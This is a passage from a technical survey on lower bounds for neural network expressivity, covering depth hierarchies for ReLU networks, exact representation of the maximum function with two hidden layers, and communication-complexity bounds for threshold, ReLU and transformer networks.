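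$$\frac{2^d}{2dL}$$

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, however large its weights. (Safran includes the output layer in the depth $k$ of the shallower network, so the paper has $k-1$ where this formula has $L$.)

The construction resembles the sawtooth, but each new layer makes $2^d$ copies of the previous function instead of two. It starts from a ridge over the cube $(-1,1)^d$, $h_0(x) = \max(0,\,1-|x_1|)$, which one hidden layer can compute. A network with no hidden layer can only compute a linear function, and the best linear approximation to $h_0$ is the constant ½, which has a mean squared error of 1/12.

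Next, Safran puts a tiny cube near each of the $2^d$ corners of a larger cube and builds a map $S$ that magnifies each tiny cube to full size. One hidden layer is enough to compute $S$, which subtracts the position of the corner near the input and divides by the size of the tiny cube. The function $h_1 = h_0(S(x))$ then contains a copy of the ridge in every tiny cube. Applying $S$ again gives $h_2 = h_1(S(x))$, with $4^d$ copies, and so on. The inputs are spread evenly over the copies.

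Safran shifts each tiny cube slightly away from its corner and makes the cubes so small that no hyperplane touches more than $d$ of them. A ReLU neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane, and if the cubes sat exactly at the corners, one hyperplane could cut through half of them, just as the plane containing a face of an ordinary cube passes through four of its eight corners. The map $S$ must undo these shifts, so its layer has on the order of $d^4$ neurons.

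The lower bound then follows one layer at a time. Suppose a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $w$ tries to approximate $h_L$. Its first layer has at most $w$ hyperplanes, which touch at most $wd$ of the $2^d$ cubes. In every other cube each first-layer neuron is either on throughout or off throughout, so the whole layer is linear there and can merge into the next one. Inside such a cube the network is really one with $L-1$ hidden layers trying to approximate a copy of $h_{L-1}$. Repeating this until no hidden layers are left gives

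$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac1{12}\left(1-\frac{wd}{2^d}\right)^{L}.$$

For widths up to $2^d/(2dL)$, the last factor is at least ½, so the error is at least 1/24. A network this narrow can therefore at best halve the error it would get by always outputting ½.

With 30 inputs, the bound is about 17.9 million neurons for one hidden layer, or 573 million parameters if the layer is fully connected, and 8.9 million neurons per layer for two. Safran leaves $C$ unspecified, but the steps of the proof give the deeper network a layer of roughly 9 million neurons at $d = 30$. The theorem therefore shows a twofold saving in width from one hidden layer to two and none from two to three. The gap grows quickly with more inputs, and at $d = 50$ the deeper network's widest layer has about 70 million neurons, compared with 11 trillion for a single hidden layer.

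The serious limitation is the scale of the inputs. The cubes must shrink to a size of order $2^{-C_0d^3}$, where $C_0$ is another constant, so that no hyperplane touches more than $d$ of them. At $d = 30$ their sides are below $2^{-26{,}000}$, while 64-bit numbers are about $2^{-53}$ apart near ½, so a computer using them could not represent the different points inside one copy. Safran states the theorem after stretching the inputs until the function's slope is at most 1, which moves all of them to a distance from the origin that is exponential in $d^3$. Rescaling can bring the inputs closer by making the function steeper, but it can't remove the exponential factor. The sawtooth has a milder version of the same problem, since its slope is $2^k$.

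It is an open question whether one extra layer saves exponentially many neurons when the slope and the distances are both moderate. A proof for networks deeper than the first few layers would also settle old problems about threshold circuits, discussed in a later section. Safran has proved an exponential saving for three hidden layers over two on an ordinary cube, in the case where the shallower network must match its target exactly.

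### Inputs that are bits

The inputs of Telgarsky and Safran are real numbers, and both proofs rely on the function changing over tiny distances. If the inputs are bits, neighbouring inputs are never close together. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, nevertheless proved a trade-off between width and depth that covers all depths. Their function multiplies together the square roots of some prime numbers, one for each input bit that is 1:

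$$P(x) = \prod_{i:\,x_i=1}\sqrt{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime. For the input 101 it is $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt5 = \sqrt{10}$.

A deep network computes this in $n$ layers, one input bit per layer. Each layer receives the product so far and its own bit. One of its two neurons keeps the product as it is, and the other multiplies it by $\sqrt{p_i}$. A large negative weight on the bit (or on its opposite) shuts off the unwanted neuron.

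The lower bound counts paths instead of pieces. A path runs from an input or a bias through one neuron in each later layer to the output, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. Only some paths are active for a given input. Because the inputs are bits, the output is the sum of the weights of the active paths that start at a 1 or at a bias. Every output is therefore a sum of some of the same fixed path weights. There are at most on the order of $w^d$ of these, where $w$ is the width, which is at least $n$, and $d$ here is the number of layers including the output layer.

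The $2^n$ values of $P$ are independent in a strong sense. With two bits they are 1, $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt6$, and none of these is a sum of fractional multiples of the others. By a theorem of Besicovitch from 1940 the same is true for any number of primes. Sums of fewer than $2^n$ fixed numbers cannot produce $2^n$ independent values, so

$$w^d = \Omega(2^n).$$

For 100 bits and four hidden layers, $d$ is 5 and the width must be about $2^{20}$, or a million, ignoring the constant. With 99 hidden layers, the formula gives a width of about 2, so the theorem doesn't show that the hundredth layer saves anything. Krishnan and Mossel's result is a trade-off over a wide range of depths, but unlike Safran's, it doesn't separate any two fixed depths.

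It also depends on the output being exact. A threshold circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can compute $P$ rounded to a polynomial number of binary digits, by adding the logarithms of the factors and then taking the exponential. The proof relies on an independence that holds only among the exact square roots. A lower bound of this kind for yes/no outputs and weights of limited precision would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

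## The maximum of n numbers as a test of exact representation

The standard test for exact computation by ReLU networks is MAX_n, the function that returns the largest of n numbers. Counting pieces gives only weak bounds for it, as the previous section noted, so lower bounds for it need other methods. It matters because of a theorem that Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun published in 2005. They showed that every continuous piecewise linear function f of d inputs is a signed sum of maxima,

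$$f(x) = \sum_i \pm\,\mathrm{MAX}_{d+1}(A_i(x)),$$

where each $A_i$ turns the d inputs into d + 1 weighted sums. The tent map, for example, is MAX_2(0, 2x) − MAX_2(0, 4x − 2).

A network for MAX_{d+1} therefore gives a network of the same depth for every piecewise linear function of d inputs, by running one copy for each term in parallel and adding the outputs. So if some number of hidden layers is enough to represent MAX_n for every n, it is enough to represent the function computed by any ReLU network, however deep.

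### A knockout tournament

The larger of two numbers takes three neurons:

$$\max(a,b) = \max(0,\,b-a) + \max(0,a) - \max(0,-a).$$

For a = 3 and b = 5 this is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5. A network can find the largest of eight numbers by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The first hidden layer compares four pairs with 12 neurons, the second compares the four winners with 6, and the third compares the last two with 3. That makes 21 neurons and, if the layers are fully connected, 211 parameters, of which only 55 need to be nonzero. In general, this method takes $\log_2 n$ hidden layers, rounded up.

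A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot exactly represent MAX_3, the maximum of three numbers. Each neuron in such a network makes a kink along an entire plane, equally sharp everywhere on it. If several neurons share a plane, their combined kink is also equally sharp everywhere. But MAX_3 has a kink on the plane $x_1 = x_2$ only where $x_3$ is smaller than both. Where $x_3$ is larger, small changes in $x_1$ or $x_2$ have no effect. Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu proved this result in 2017, but their proof overlooked the possibility that neurons sharing a plane cancel each other's kinks. Safran (2026) closed this gap in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*.

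### The depth conjecture and its fall

In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu, Marco Di Summa and Martin Skutella conjectured that the tournament has the least possible depth, so that MAX_5 would need three hidden layers and MAX_9 four, at any width. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights. Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert then allowed fractional weights and showed that if some prime $p$ divides none of the denominators, MAX_n needs at least $\lceil \log_p n \rceil$ hidden layers. The only primes that divide the denominators of decimal fractions are 2 and 5, so $p$ can be 3 and the bound is $\lceil \log_3 n \rceil$.

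The conjecture is false if the weights can be arbitrary fractions. Egor Bakaev and colleagues found a network with two hidden layers that computes MAX_5. In July 2026, Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues reached MAX_12 by computer search in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found two-hidden-layer networks for five to eight inputs.

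Ruess and colleagues tried to write MAX_n as a weighted sum of simple blocks. Each block takes two sums of pairwise maxima and returns the larger, which needs two hidden layers. They averaged every block over all orderings of the inputs, so they only had to check the sum on sorted inputs. On those inputs, MAX_n is the last number, and each pairwise maximum is whichever of its two numbers comes later. This reduced the problem to a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. For n = 12, the search had about 12.3 million candidate blocks, and the solution uses 16,536 of them. The computation for n = 13 exceeded the available resources.

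In October 2026, *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues) settled the question for every n by proving that any ReLU network, whatever its depth, has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. Two is the fewest possible in general, because MAX_3 needs two. AI models contributed substantially to both of the paper's proofs, and Claude Code translated one of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

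So for exact representation with real weights, a lower bound on depth alone cannot exceed two hidden layers. The remaining question is how wide those two layers must be.

### Building a simplex from pyramids

The proof represents functions as convex shapes. The function $ax + by$ becomes the point (a, b), and the maximum of several such functions becomes the smallest convex shape that contains their points. The maximum of 0, x and y therefore becomes the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the maximum of 0, x, y and z becomes a tetrahedron. In general, MAX_n becomes a simplex, which generalizes these shapes to n corners.

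Adding two functions corresponds to adding their shapes, that is, taking every sum of a point from one shape and a point from the other. Two segments add up to a parallelogram, and a triangle and a segment add up to a prism. The maximum of two functions corresponds to the smallest convex shape that contains both of their shapes.

A pairwise maximum corresponds to a segment, so the first hidden layer can make sums of segments, such as parallelograms and their higher-dimensional versions, parallelepipeds. The second layer can take the maximum of such a sum and a linear function, which adds one more point and gives a pyramid with a parallelepiped as its base. Brunck and colleagues call these shapes "paramids".

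Cutting a shape into pieces costs no extra layers. If a cut divides a shape into two pieces with a common face, the function of the whole plus the function of the face equals the sum of the functions of the two pieces. A prism, for example, can be cut into a tetrahedron and a pyramid over a parallelogram, with a triangle between them:

$$\underbrace{\max(0,x,y)+\max(0,z)}_{\text{prism}} + \underbrace{\max(x,y,z)}_{\text{shared triangle}} = \underbrace{\max(0,x,y,z)}_{\text{tetrahedron}} + \underbrace{\max\bigl(z,\ \max(x,y)+\max(0,z)\bigr)}_{\text{pyramid}}.$$

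For x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, both sides equal 8. Solving for the tetrahedron term gives the largest of four numbers by adding and subtracting terms that each need at most two hidden layers. A tournament of pairwise comparisons already computes the maximum of four numbers in two hidden layers, but this method extends to any number of inputs.

The general proof is by induction on n. It builds the simplex from pyramids, up to an error made of lower-dimensional shapes. These shapes correspond to maxima of fewer than n numbers, which earlier steps of the induction already cover.

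In the more direct of the two proofs, Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex n times, centre it on the origin and cut it wherever a coordinate is zero. For n = 3, the enlarged triangle has nine times the original area. The cuts divide it into three copies of the original triangle, meeting at the centre, and three parallelograms at the corners, each with twice the original area. The parallelograms are sums of segments, so they count as lower-dimensional. For every n, the cuts produce n copies of the original simplex, and all other pieces are sums of lower-dimensional simplices.

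The remaining step is to cover these pieces with pyramids whose tips are at the centre, some counted positively and some negatively. Each pyramid belongs to an ordering of the coordinates. Whether it contains a given point depends on the sizes of the point's coordinates and on their running totals in that order. After positive and negative pyramids cancel, the only orderings left are those in which the running total rises whenever it is below a certain level and falls whenever it is above. The number of such orderings depends only on how many coordinates are positive, so it is the same throughout each piece. Each copy of the simplex ends up with weight (n − 1)!, and the n copies together have weight n!, so the sum is divided by n!. For eight inputs the sum has 2,580,480 pyramids, not counting the lower-dimensional corrections.

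### What two layers cost

Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, simplified the construction and counted its neurons. For N ≥ 3 inputs the two hidden layers have widths

$$h_1 = \binom N2 + N + 1, \qquad h_2 = 3^{N-2}\,C_N - N(N-1) + 2,$$

$$C_N = \sum_{m=2}^{N-1}\binom Nm\,\frac{m!}{2}\,(N-m)\,m^{N-m-1}.$$

The first layer computes $\max(0, x_i - x_j)$ for every pair, and a few more neurons pass on the inputs themselves. $C_N$ counts the pyramids using trees that Zimmermann calls caterpillars, each with a spine of m inputs and other inputs attached to the spine as leaves. There are $\binom Nm m!/2$ possible spines, since reversing a spine gives the same spine. One of the other N − m inputs becomes the tip of the pyramid, and each of the remaining N − m − 1 can attach to any of the m inputs in the spine. The factor $3^{N-2}$ accounts for the faces of the pyramids, because each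 of the tree's N − 2 edges can contribute a ReLU output, a plain difference or nothing.

For N = 8, $C_8$ is 681,576, and the widths are 37 and 496,868,850. A fully connected network with those widths has about 19.4 billion parameters, compared with 211 for the tournament network.

These widths are only upper bounds, because the formula counts every term the construction might use, including some that may have coefficient zero or duplicate other terms. For eight inputs, Ruess and colleagues' solution gives a smaller network. It consists of 69 averaged blocks, and writing out every ordering takes at most 3 × 69 × 8! (about 8.3 million) neurons in the second layer.

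*A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a construction for six inputs. It places the inputs at the corners of a hexagon and takes the pairwise maxima along the six sides and six short diagonals. Twelve times the overall maximum equals twice the sum of the side maxima plus a signed sum of 39 absolute values, each of a linear combination of these twelve maxima. The second layer uses one neuron for each absolute value and two more for the remaining linear terms. A computer search found the identity, but the proof uses only algebra that can be checked by hand.

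| Network | Widths for 6 inputs | Widths for 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, three hidden layers | 9, 5, 3 | 12, 6, 3 |
| Zimmermann, two hidden layers | 22, 315,872 | 37, 496,868,850 |
| Ruess and colleagues, two hidden layers | 27, at most 8,640 | 44, at most 8,346,240 |
| Myrisiotis, two hidden layers | 17, 41 | no network given |

Myrisiotis's network has 899 parameters when fully connected, and nobody knows whether it is the smallest. The second-layer widths for six inputs range from 41 to 315,872, so the general constructions provide little information about the minimum.

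### Lower bounds on the width

In January 2026 Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of at least about $n^2/8$ to compute MAX_n, however large its weights. The proof first converts the network into one without biases in which every first-layer neuron has nonzero weights on at least two inputs, which can double the width. It then takes a graph with one vertex for each input and an edge between every two vertices. For each first-layer neuron, it removes the edge between two inputs on which that neuron has nonzero weights.

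If the first layer is narrow, most of the lines remain. By a classical theorem, a graph on n dots with more than $n^2/4$ lines contains a triangle. The triangle's corners are three inputs, and every first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight on some input outside the triangle. Setting all the outside inputs to suitable, very large negative values fixes the sign of every first-layer neuron's weighted sum, whatever values between 0 and 1 the three inputs take. The first layer is then linear in the three inputs and can be merged into the second. This leaves a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible. So the first layer must have enough neurons to remove every triangle.

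For 100 inputs the bound is 1,224 neurons. In September 2026 Shunqi Lu proved a sharper bound, showing that the first layer needs at least $\binom n2 - \lfloor 4n/3\rfloor$ neurons. For 100 inputs that is 4,817, and Zimmermann's network has 5,051 neurons in its first layer, so the minimum width of the first layer is now known almost exactly for large n.

Safran's argument also works for deeper networks, since a stronger version of the theorem about triangles finds larger groups of inputs that are all connected to each other. Each step removes one layer and leaves a maximum of fewer numbers. With L hidden layers the width must be at least

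$$0.1\,n^{\,1+1/(2^{L-1}-1)},$$

provided that L + 1 is at most $\log_2\log_2 n$. For three hidden layers the exponent is 4/3. With 65,536 inputs, the smallest number for which the theorem covers three layers, the width must be at least about 264,000. The tournament has 16 hidden layers for that many inputs, and its widest has 98,304 neurons, so greater depth provably saves width here. The saving is modest, and the bound gets closer to linear in n with every added layer.

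The second layer may need to be so wide because the network must compute the maximum exactly. Safran, Daniel Reichman and Paul Valiant showed in 2024 that two hidden layers of width about $n^2$ can approximate the maximum with arbitrarily small average squared error, though the weights must grow as the error shrinks.

### Why the weights need many digits

The theorem of Averkov and colleagues also gives a lower bound on precision. Suppose that a network with two hidden layers and rational weights computes MAX_n. For every prime p below $\sqrt n$, $\log_p n$ is more than 2, so some weight must have a denominator divisible by p. Any common denominator of the weights is therefore divisible by every prime below $\sqrt n$. For 100 inputs these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product, 210, takes 8 bits. For 10,000 inputs there are 25 such primes, and their product takes 121 bits. In general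 the common denominator needs at least about $\sqrt n$ bits, and Brunck and colleagues show that a number of bits polynomial in n is enough.

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, each a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so a stored weight can never equal 1/3. Two hidden layers with such weights therefore cannot compute MAX_10 exactly, even with unlimited width and no rounding in the arithmetic. For 1,000 inputs, the same theorem requires at least seven hidden layers, and the tournament has ten. The number of layers needed for exact computation with these weights still grows with n. However, rounding 1/3 to many digits does little harm if the inputs stay within a fixed range and a small error is acceptable.

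Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, asked for the smallest positive integer N such that a network with two hidden layers and integer weights can compute N·MAX_n. For six inputs, N is 2, so it is enough to halve the output, which floating-point weights can do. For seven inputs, N is either 2 or 6, and Cheng could not determine which. If it is 6, floating-point networks with two hidden layers already cannot represent MAX_7 exactly.

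### A function that two layers can compute only at great width

The theorem of Brunck and colleagues does not rule out that giving up a layer is sometimes extremely expensive, and for some functions it is. Alongside the approximation hierarchy described in the previous section, Safran's August paper contains a result about exact computation on the ordinary cube $(-1,1)^d$. It gives a function with values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most $2\sqrt d$. Three hidden layers with widths of at most $Cd^4$, 2d and 1 compute it, where C is a constant. Any network with two hidden layers that agrees with it everywhere on the cube needs at least

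$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{d}$$

neurons in its first layer. For d = 100 that is about $6\times10^{27}$, compared with $C\times10^8$ for the widest layer of the deeper network.

The proof uses points near which the function looks like the largest of 0, x and y. No network with one hidden layer matches the function in any neighbourhood of such a point. If no first-layer neuron of a network with two hidden layers switches on or off at the point, the first layer merges into the second there, as in the proof for the maximum, leaving one hidden layer, which is not enough. So every such point must lie on the boundary of some first-layer neuron.

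Safran starts from the function $\max(0,\,1-|x_1|-\dots-|x_d|)$. It has $2^{d-1}$ of these points with the first d − 1 coordinates equal to ±1/(d − 1) and the last equal to 0. An extra hidden layer shifts the points, as in the approximation hierarchy, so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. The first layer therefore needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ neurons.

The same argument cannot give an exponential bound for the maximum. MAX_n looks like the largest of three numbers at the points where three or more inputs tie for largest, and all of these points lie on planes $x_i = x_j$. There are only n(n − 1)/2 such planes, so a first layer of quadratic width can cover them all. If the maximum needs exponential width with two hidden layers, that width must be in the second layer, and nobody has proved a lower bound on the second layer's width that grows with n. For eight inputs, Lu's bound on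 the first layer implies that a fully connected network with two hidden layers needs at least 183 parameters. The smallest such network that the general constructions guarantee has about 384 million parameters.

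## Counting the information a layer can pass on

The lower bounds for computing the maximum require real-valued inputs. If the inputs are bits, a single neuron is enough, because the largest of them is $1 - \max(0,\,1 - x_1 - \dots - x_n)$. For yes/no functions of bits, another method gives lower bounds on size by measuring how much information a network must carry from one part of its input to another.

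### Two people and one function

Andrew Yao introduced the two-party communication model in 1979. Alice holds an n-bit string x and Bob holds an n-bit string y. Both know the function f(x, y) they must compute, and they agree beforehand on a protocol for exchanging messages. Only the bits they send count. The communication complexity of f is the number of bits the best protocol needs on its worst input.

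The standard example is the inner product modulo 2,

$$\mathrm{IP}(x,y) = x_1y_1 + \dots + x_ny_n \pmod 2,$$

which is 1 when the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 0110 there is one such position, so the answer is 1.

To see how many bits this takes, we can write the function as a table with a row for every x and a column for every y. Each bit from Alice narrows down the rows and each bit from Bob narrows down the columns. The inputs that lead to the same conversation therefore form a rectangle, a set of rows crossed with a set of columns, and the answer must be the same throughout it. By Lindsey's lemma, a rectangle on which the inner product is constant covers at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ entries. The protocol therefore needs at least $2^n$ different conversations, which takes at least n bits. Allowing randomness and errors doesn't help much,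 since Alice and Bob still need about n/2 bits to do slightly better than guessing.

### From neurons to messages

Nisan (1994) used this to prove a lower bound for threshold networks in *The communication complexity of threshold gates*. Suppose Alice and Bob want to evaluate one threshold neuron whose m inputs are divided between them. Alice adds up her part of the weighted sum, Bob subtracts his part from the threshold, and they only need to find out whose number is larger.

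The numbers may be too long to send, because every threshold neuron is equivalent to one with whole-number weights of $O(m\log m)$ binary digits, which for 2,000 inputs can mean thousands of digits. So Alice and Bob use binary search to find the first digit where their numbers differ. At each step they test whether two strings of digits are equal by comparing the parity of the digits at positions chosen at random in advance. If the strings differ, the parities differ half the time, so $k$ comparisons miss a difference with probability $2^{-k}$. About 15 steps are enough for 2,000 inputs. In general, a careful version of the search takes $O(\log m)$ bits.

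Alice and Bob can now evaluate a whole network neuron by neuron, with both learning every output. For s neurons, this takes about $s\log n$ bits of communication. If the network computes the inner product, they must exchange at least about n/2 bits, so the network needs $\Omega(n/\log n)$ neurons, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. Nisan proves the same bound for disjointness, the question of whether the two strings have no 1 in the same position.

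The constant is poor. For n = 1,000, $n/\log_2 n$ is about 100, but working out the error probabilities for the simple form of the protocol proves only that the network needs about four neurons.

In 1990, Roman Smolensky proved a lower bound of $n/\log n$ for the inner product with small whole-number weights. Vwani Roychowdhury, Alon Orlitsky and Kai-Yeung Siu then proved a bound of order $n$ for any weights, as did Hans Dietmar Gröger and György Turán by another method. Nisan's bound is slightly weaker, but its proof is simpler and also covers disjointness.

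A neuron may have any number of inputs, so even a lower bound of ten neurons isn't obvious. The result is less useful for parameters. Every input bit matters, as with parity, so the network needs at least $2n$ nonzero weights, which is already more than $n/\log n$.

The method gives a much larger lower bound if the network has one hidden layer and its output neuron takes a plain majority vote of s hidden threshold neurons. Alice and Bob can then pick one hidden neuron at random and evaluate it. Its output is correct slightly more than half the time, with an advantage of about 1/s. The protocol takes only $O(\log n + \log s)$ bits, while the inner product needs about $n/2 - \log s$ bits even for this small an advantage. So s must be exponential in n.

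### ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron outputs a real number, which Alice and Bob cannot announce in a few bits. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) observed in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* that Alice and Bob can instead track which neurons are on. Once they know this for the earlier layers, the next neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the input bits, and they can use Nisan's protocol to find out whether it is positive. Repeating this for each neuron again gives a lower bound of $\Omega(n/\log n)$ neurons.

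An argument with a referee also removes the logarithm from the bound for exact computation. Alice and Bob each give the referee a real number, and the referee announces which is larger. Evaluating a neuron takes one announcement. Since the inner product and disjointness each need order n announcements, a ReLU network computing either one needs order n neurons.

For n = 1,000, a network can compute each product $x_i y_i$ as $\max(0, x_i + y_i - 1)$, add the products with one neuron, and find the parity of the sum with ten tent maps. This network has 1,021 neurons and 4,050 nonzero parameters, about twice the lower bound of 2,000 parameters.

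The $n/\log n$ bound holds even if the network is only right on average. Suppose its root-mean-square error over random inputs is at most 1/20. Its output can then be off by ½ or more on at most 1% of the inputs. For any x and y, Alice and Bob choose random strings x′ and y′ and use the identity

$$\mathrm{IP}(x,y) = \mathrm{IP}(x{+}x',\,y{+}y') + \mathrm{IP}(x{+}x',\,y') + \mathrm{IP}(x',\,y{+}y') + \mathrm{IP}(x',\,y') \pmod 2.$$

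Each of the four inputs on the right-hand side is uniformly random, so the network gets all four correct with probability at least 96%. A network that is correct on most inputs therefore gives a protocol that, for every input, is correct with high probability.

Vardi and colleagues carry these bounds over to real-valued inputs. They extend the yes/no function from the corners of the cube $[0,1]^d$ to the whole cube and spread the input distribution out around the corners. The extended function has a slope of at most 4, so it lacks the sawtooth's steep teeth. Approximating it still takes at least order $d/\log d$ ReLU neurons, and order $d$ are enough.

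Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, had proved a bound of almost the same size by a different method. Their function, due to Alexander Andreev, looks up a bit in a table of n/2 input bits, and each bit of the address is the parity of a separate block of the other inputs. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a threshold output, they prove a lower bound of order $n^{1-\delta}$ neurons for any small δ > 0. They fix most of the inputs at random so they can remove many neurons, but the remaining function can still be any function of the address. Counting the small networks shows that the neurons left are too few to compute every such function. Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, used a sharper form of this method to prove a bound of order $n^{3/2}/\log^3 n$ for threshold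 networks with one hidden layer.

Counting messages cannot prove a bound that large. Alice can always send Bob her whole string, so no function needs more than n + 1 bits of communication, and evaluating a neuron takes at least one bit. The bound on the number of neurons is the first quantity divided by the second, so it is never much more than n. A better method will probably be hard to find. If the depth is unrestricted, proving that some well-behaved function of d inputs needs more than order $d\log^2 d$ neurons would settle an old problem about threshold circuits, which the next section discusses.

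The bound is false for sigmoid networks. A sigmoid neuron passes on a real number that depends on its whole weighted sum, and knowing the sign of that sum doesn't make the next layer linear. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* constructs a network that computes the inner product with $O(\sqrt{n\log n})$ neurons, if the weights may be arbitrarily large and the depth may grow with $n$. For a million bits, that is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constants, while threshold and ReLU networks need on the order of a million.

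### One attention layer

A transformer reads a text as n tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. An attention layer lets tokens exchange information through H heads. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which have d numbers each. From each head, a token receives d numbers, which are a weighted average of the tokens' values, with more weight on tokens whose keys better match its query. In decoder-only transformers, the kind behind today's language models, tokens receive values only from themselves and earlier tokens. A feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. The matrices are the same for every token, so the number of parameters doesn't depend on n. In the standard design, each token's vector has Hd numbers, and the query, key and value matrices have $3(Hd)^2$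 parameters per layer in total.

Each attention head can pass on only a limited amount of information. Suppose Alice holds an n-bit string x and Bob holds an n-bit string y. A transformer with one attention layer reads x, then y, then a fixed final token, where it must output the inner product of x and y. Alice can compute what her tokens contribute to the final token's averages. For each head, she sends Bob d sums of weighted values and one sum of weights, which he needs to normalise the averages. With H heads and b bits per number, she sends H(d + 1)b bits, which is at most 2Hdb. Bob needs n bits from Alice to compute the inner product, so Hd must be at least n/(2b). For n = 1 million and b = 16, Hd must be at least 31,250, which means 2.9 billion parameters in the attention layer alone, however large the feedforward network is. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity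 in transformers* (2026) applies this argument to testing whether two m-bit strings are equal, and shows that with one head and d = 1 the precision must be at least m/2 bits.

A second layer makes the task easy. In the first layer, each token of y can look up its partner in x, and the feedforward network multiplies the two bits. In the second, the final token averages the products. This takes only a few numbers per token, each with order log n bits of precision. Alice and Bob can no longer simulate the network with little communication, because each of Bob's n tokens receives its own message from Alice's part.

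Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, found a task that one head can do efficiently, and determined almost exactly how large the head must be. Each token contains a vector and a list of q positions, and the head must output, for each token, the average of the vectors at its listed positions. One head can do this with d of order $q\log n$ plus the length of the vectors, and no head can do it if db is below a constant times q.

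The lower bound comes from a reduction from the disjointness problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of q bits and must decide whether both have a 1 in the same place. Bob sets up q pairs of positions, one for each bit. The first position in a pair always holds −1, and the second holds 1 if Bob's bit is 1 and −1 otherwise. Alice's token lists the second position of a pair if her bit is 1 and the first if it is 0. The average over the listed positions is exactly −1 if the strings have no 1 in common. Alice only has to send her token's query and a similar amount of other data, so order db bits must be enough to solve disjointness on q bits.

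Sanford and colleagues also showed that, when tokens are whole numbers, one head with d = 3 can determine, for each token, whether it and some other token sum to a multiple of a given M. One layer cannot do the same for triples if Hdb is at most $cn/\log\log n$, for some constant c. With c set to 1, a text of a million tokens requires about 14,500 16-bit numbers per token, more than GPT-3's 12,288. They conjecture that triples remain hard for any fixed number of layers, but doubt that language requires detecting such triples, because related words usually stand close together or carry other clues.

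All these arguments depend on a limit on precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) removes that limit for one-layer transformers by using the VC dimension instead of the message count. It shows that for certain tasks, either d or the size of the feedforward network that produces the output must grow as a power of n.

### Several layers

According to *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025), one layer can find the value stored under a key with Hdb growing only as a power of log n. Doing two lookups in a row in one layer requires a much larger Hdb. Suppose the text lists a table z with m entries, then an index i, then a full stop at which the model must output z(i). In one layer, the full stop's query can't depend on i, so the information it receives from the table must be enough to answer for every i. That information must therefore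 determine the whole table, which takes $m\log_2 m$ bits. For 1,000 entries and b = 16, Hd must be at least 312. With two layers, the token i can look up z(i) in the first layer and the full stop can copy the result in the second. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions once their domain is too large relative to the size of the layer.

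Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to any fixed number of layers, which nobody had done without unproven assumptions. Their task is a chain of L lookups in tables $z_1, \dots, z_L$. The first is $i_1 = z_1(i_0)$, and each later one also depends on part of a query w:

$$i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = z_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1}).$$

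The text lists the tables in reverse, with $z_L$ first, then the starting value $i_0$, and finally w. Since a token in a decoder cannot see anything after it, the tables' own tokens don't know w and can't usefully work ahead. A decoder with L + 1 layers can follow the chain one step at a time with Hdb of order a power of log n. With L layers it fails whenever

$$Hdb \le n^{1/16^L}.$$

The proof assigns each part of the text to a different player, and each round of communication stands for one layer. In a round, a player may tell the players before it in the text everything it knows, and these messages are not counted. Each of those players replies with at most 2Hdb bits for every token the asking player holds, then forgets what it was told. If a later part of the text were as long as $z_L$, the player holding it could copy the whole table. The tables therefore have to shrink very fast along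 the text, which is why the exponent is so small.

The proof then finds a large set of possible tables $z_L$ that all lead to the same replies in every round, while $i_{L-1}$ can still point to many different places in the table. The last player sees the same messages for every table in the set, so it must give the same answer for all of them. The tables must therefore agree in all of those places, but the set is too large for that, which is a contradiction.

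For fixed L, the required width grows as a small power of n. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the bound exceeds 16 bits, a single 16-bit number per token, only for texts of more than $2^{1024}$ tokens. For one layer the formula gives $n^{1/16}$, while the simple argument about the full stop gives more than n/2 for long tables. The theorem shows that a model with one layer too few needs a much larger width when n is large enough, but it gives no useful minimum for a model of practical size.

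The bound also depends on each token seeing only the text before it. In an encoder, where every token sees the whole text, each table entry can look up its continuation, so each layer halves the chain and $O(\log L)$ layers are enough. Chen and colleagues show that proving comparable bounds for encoders would be a breakthrough on threshold circuits.

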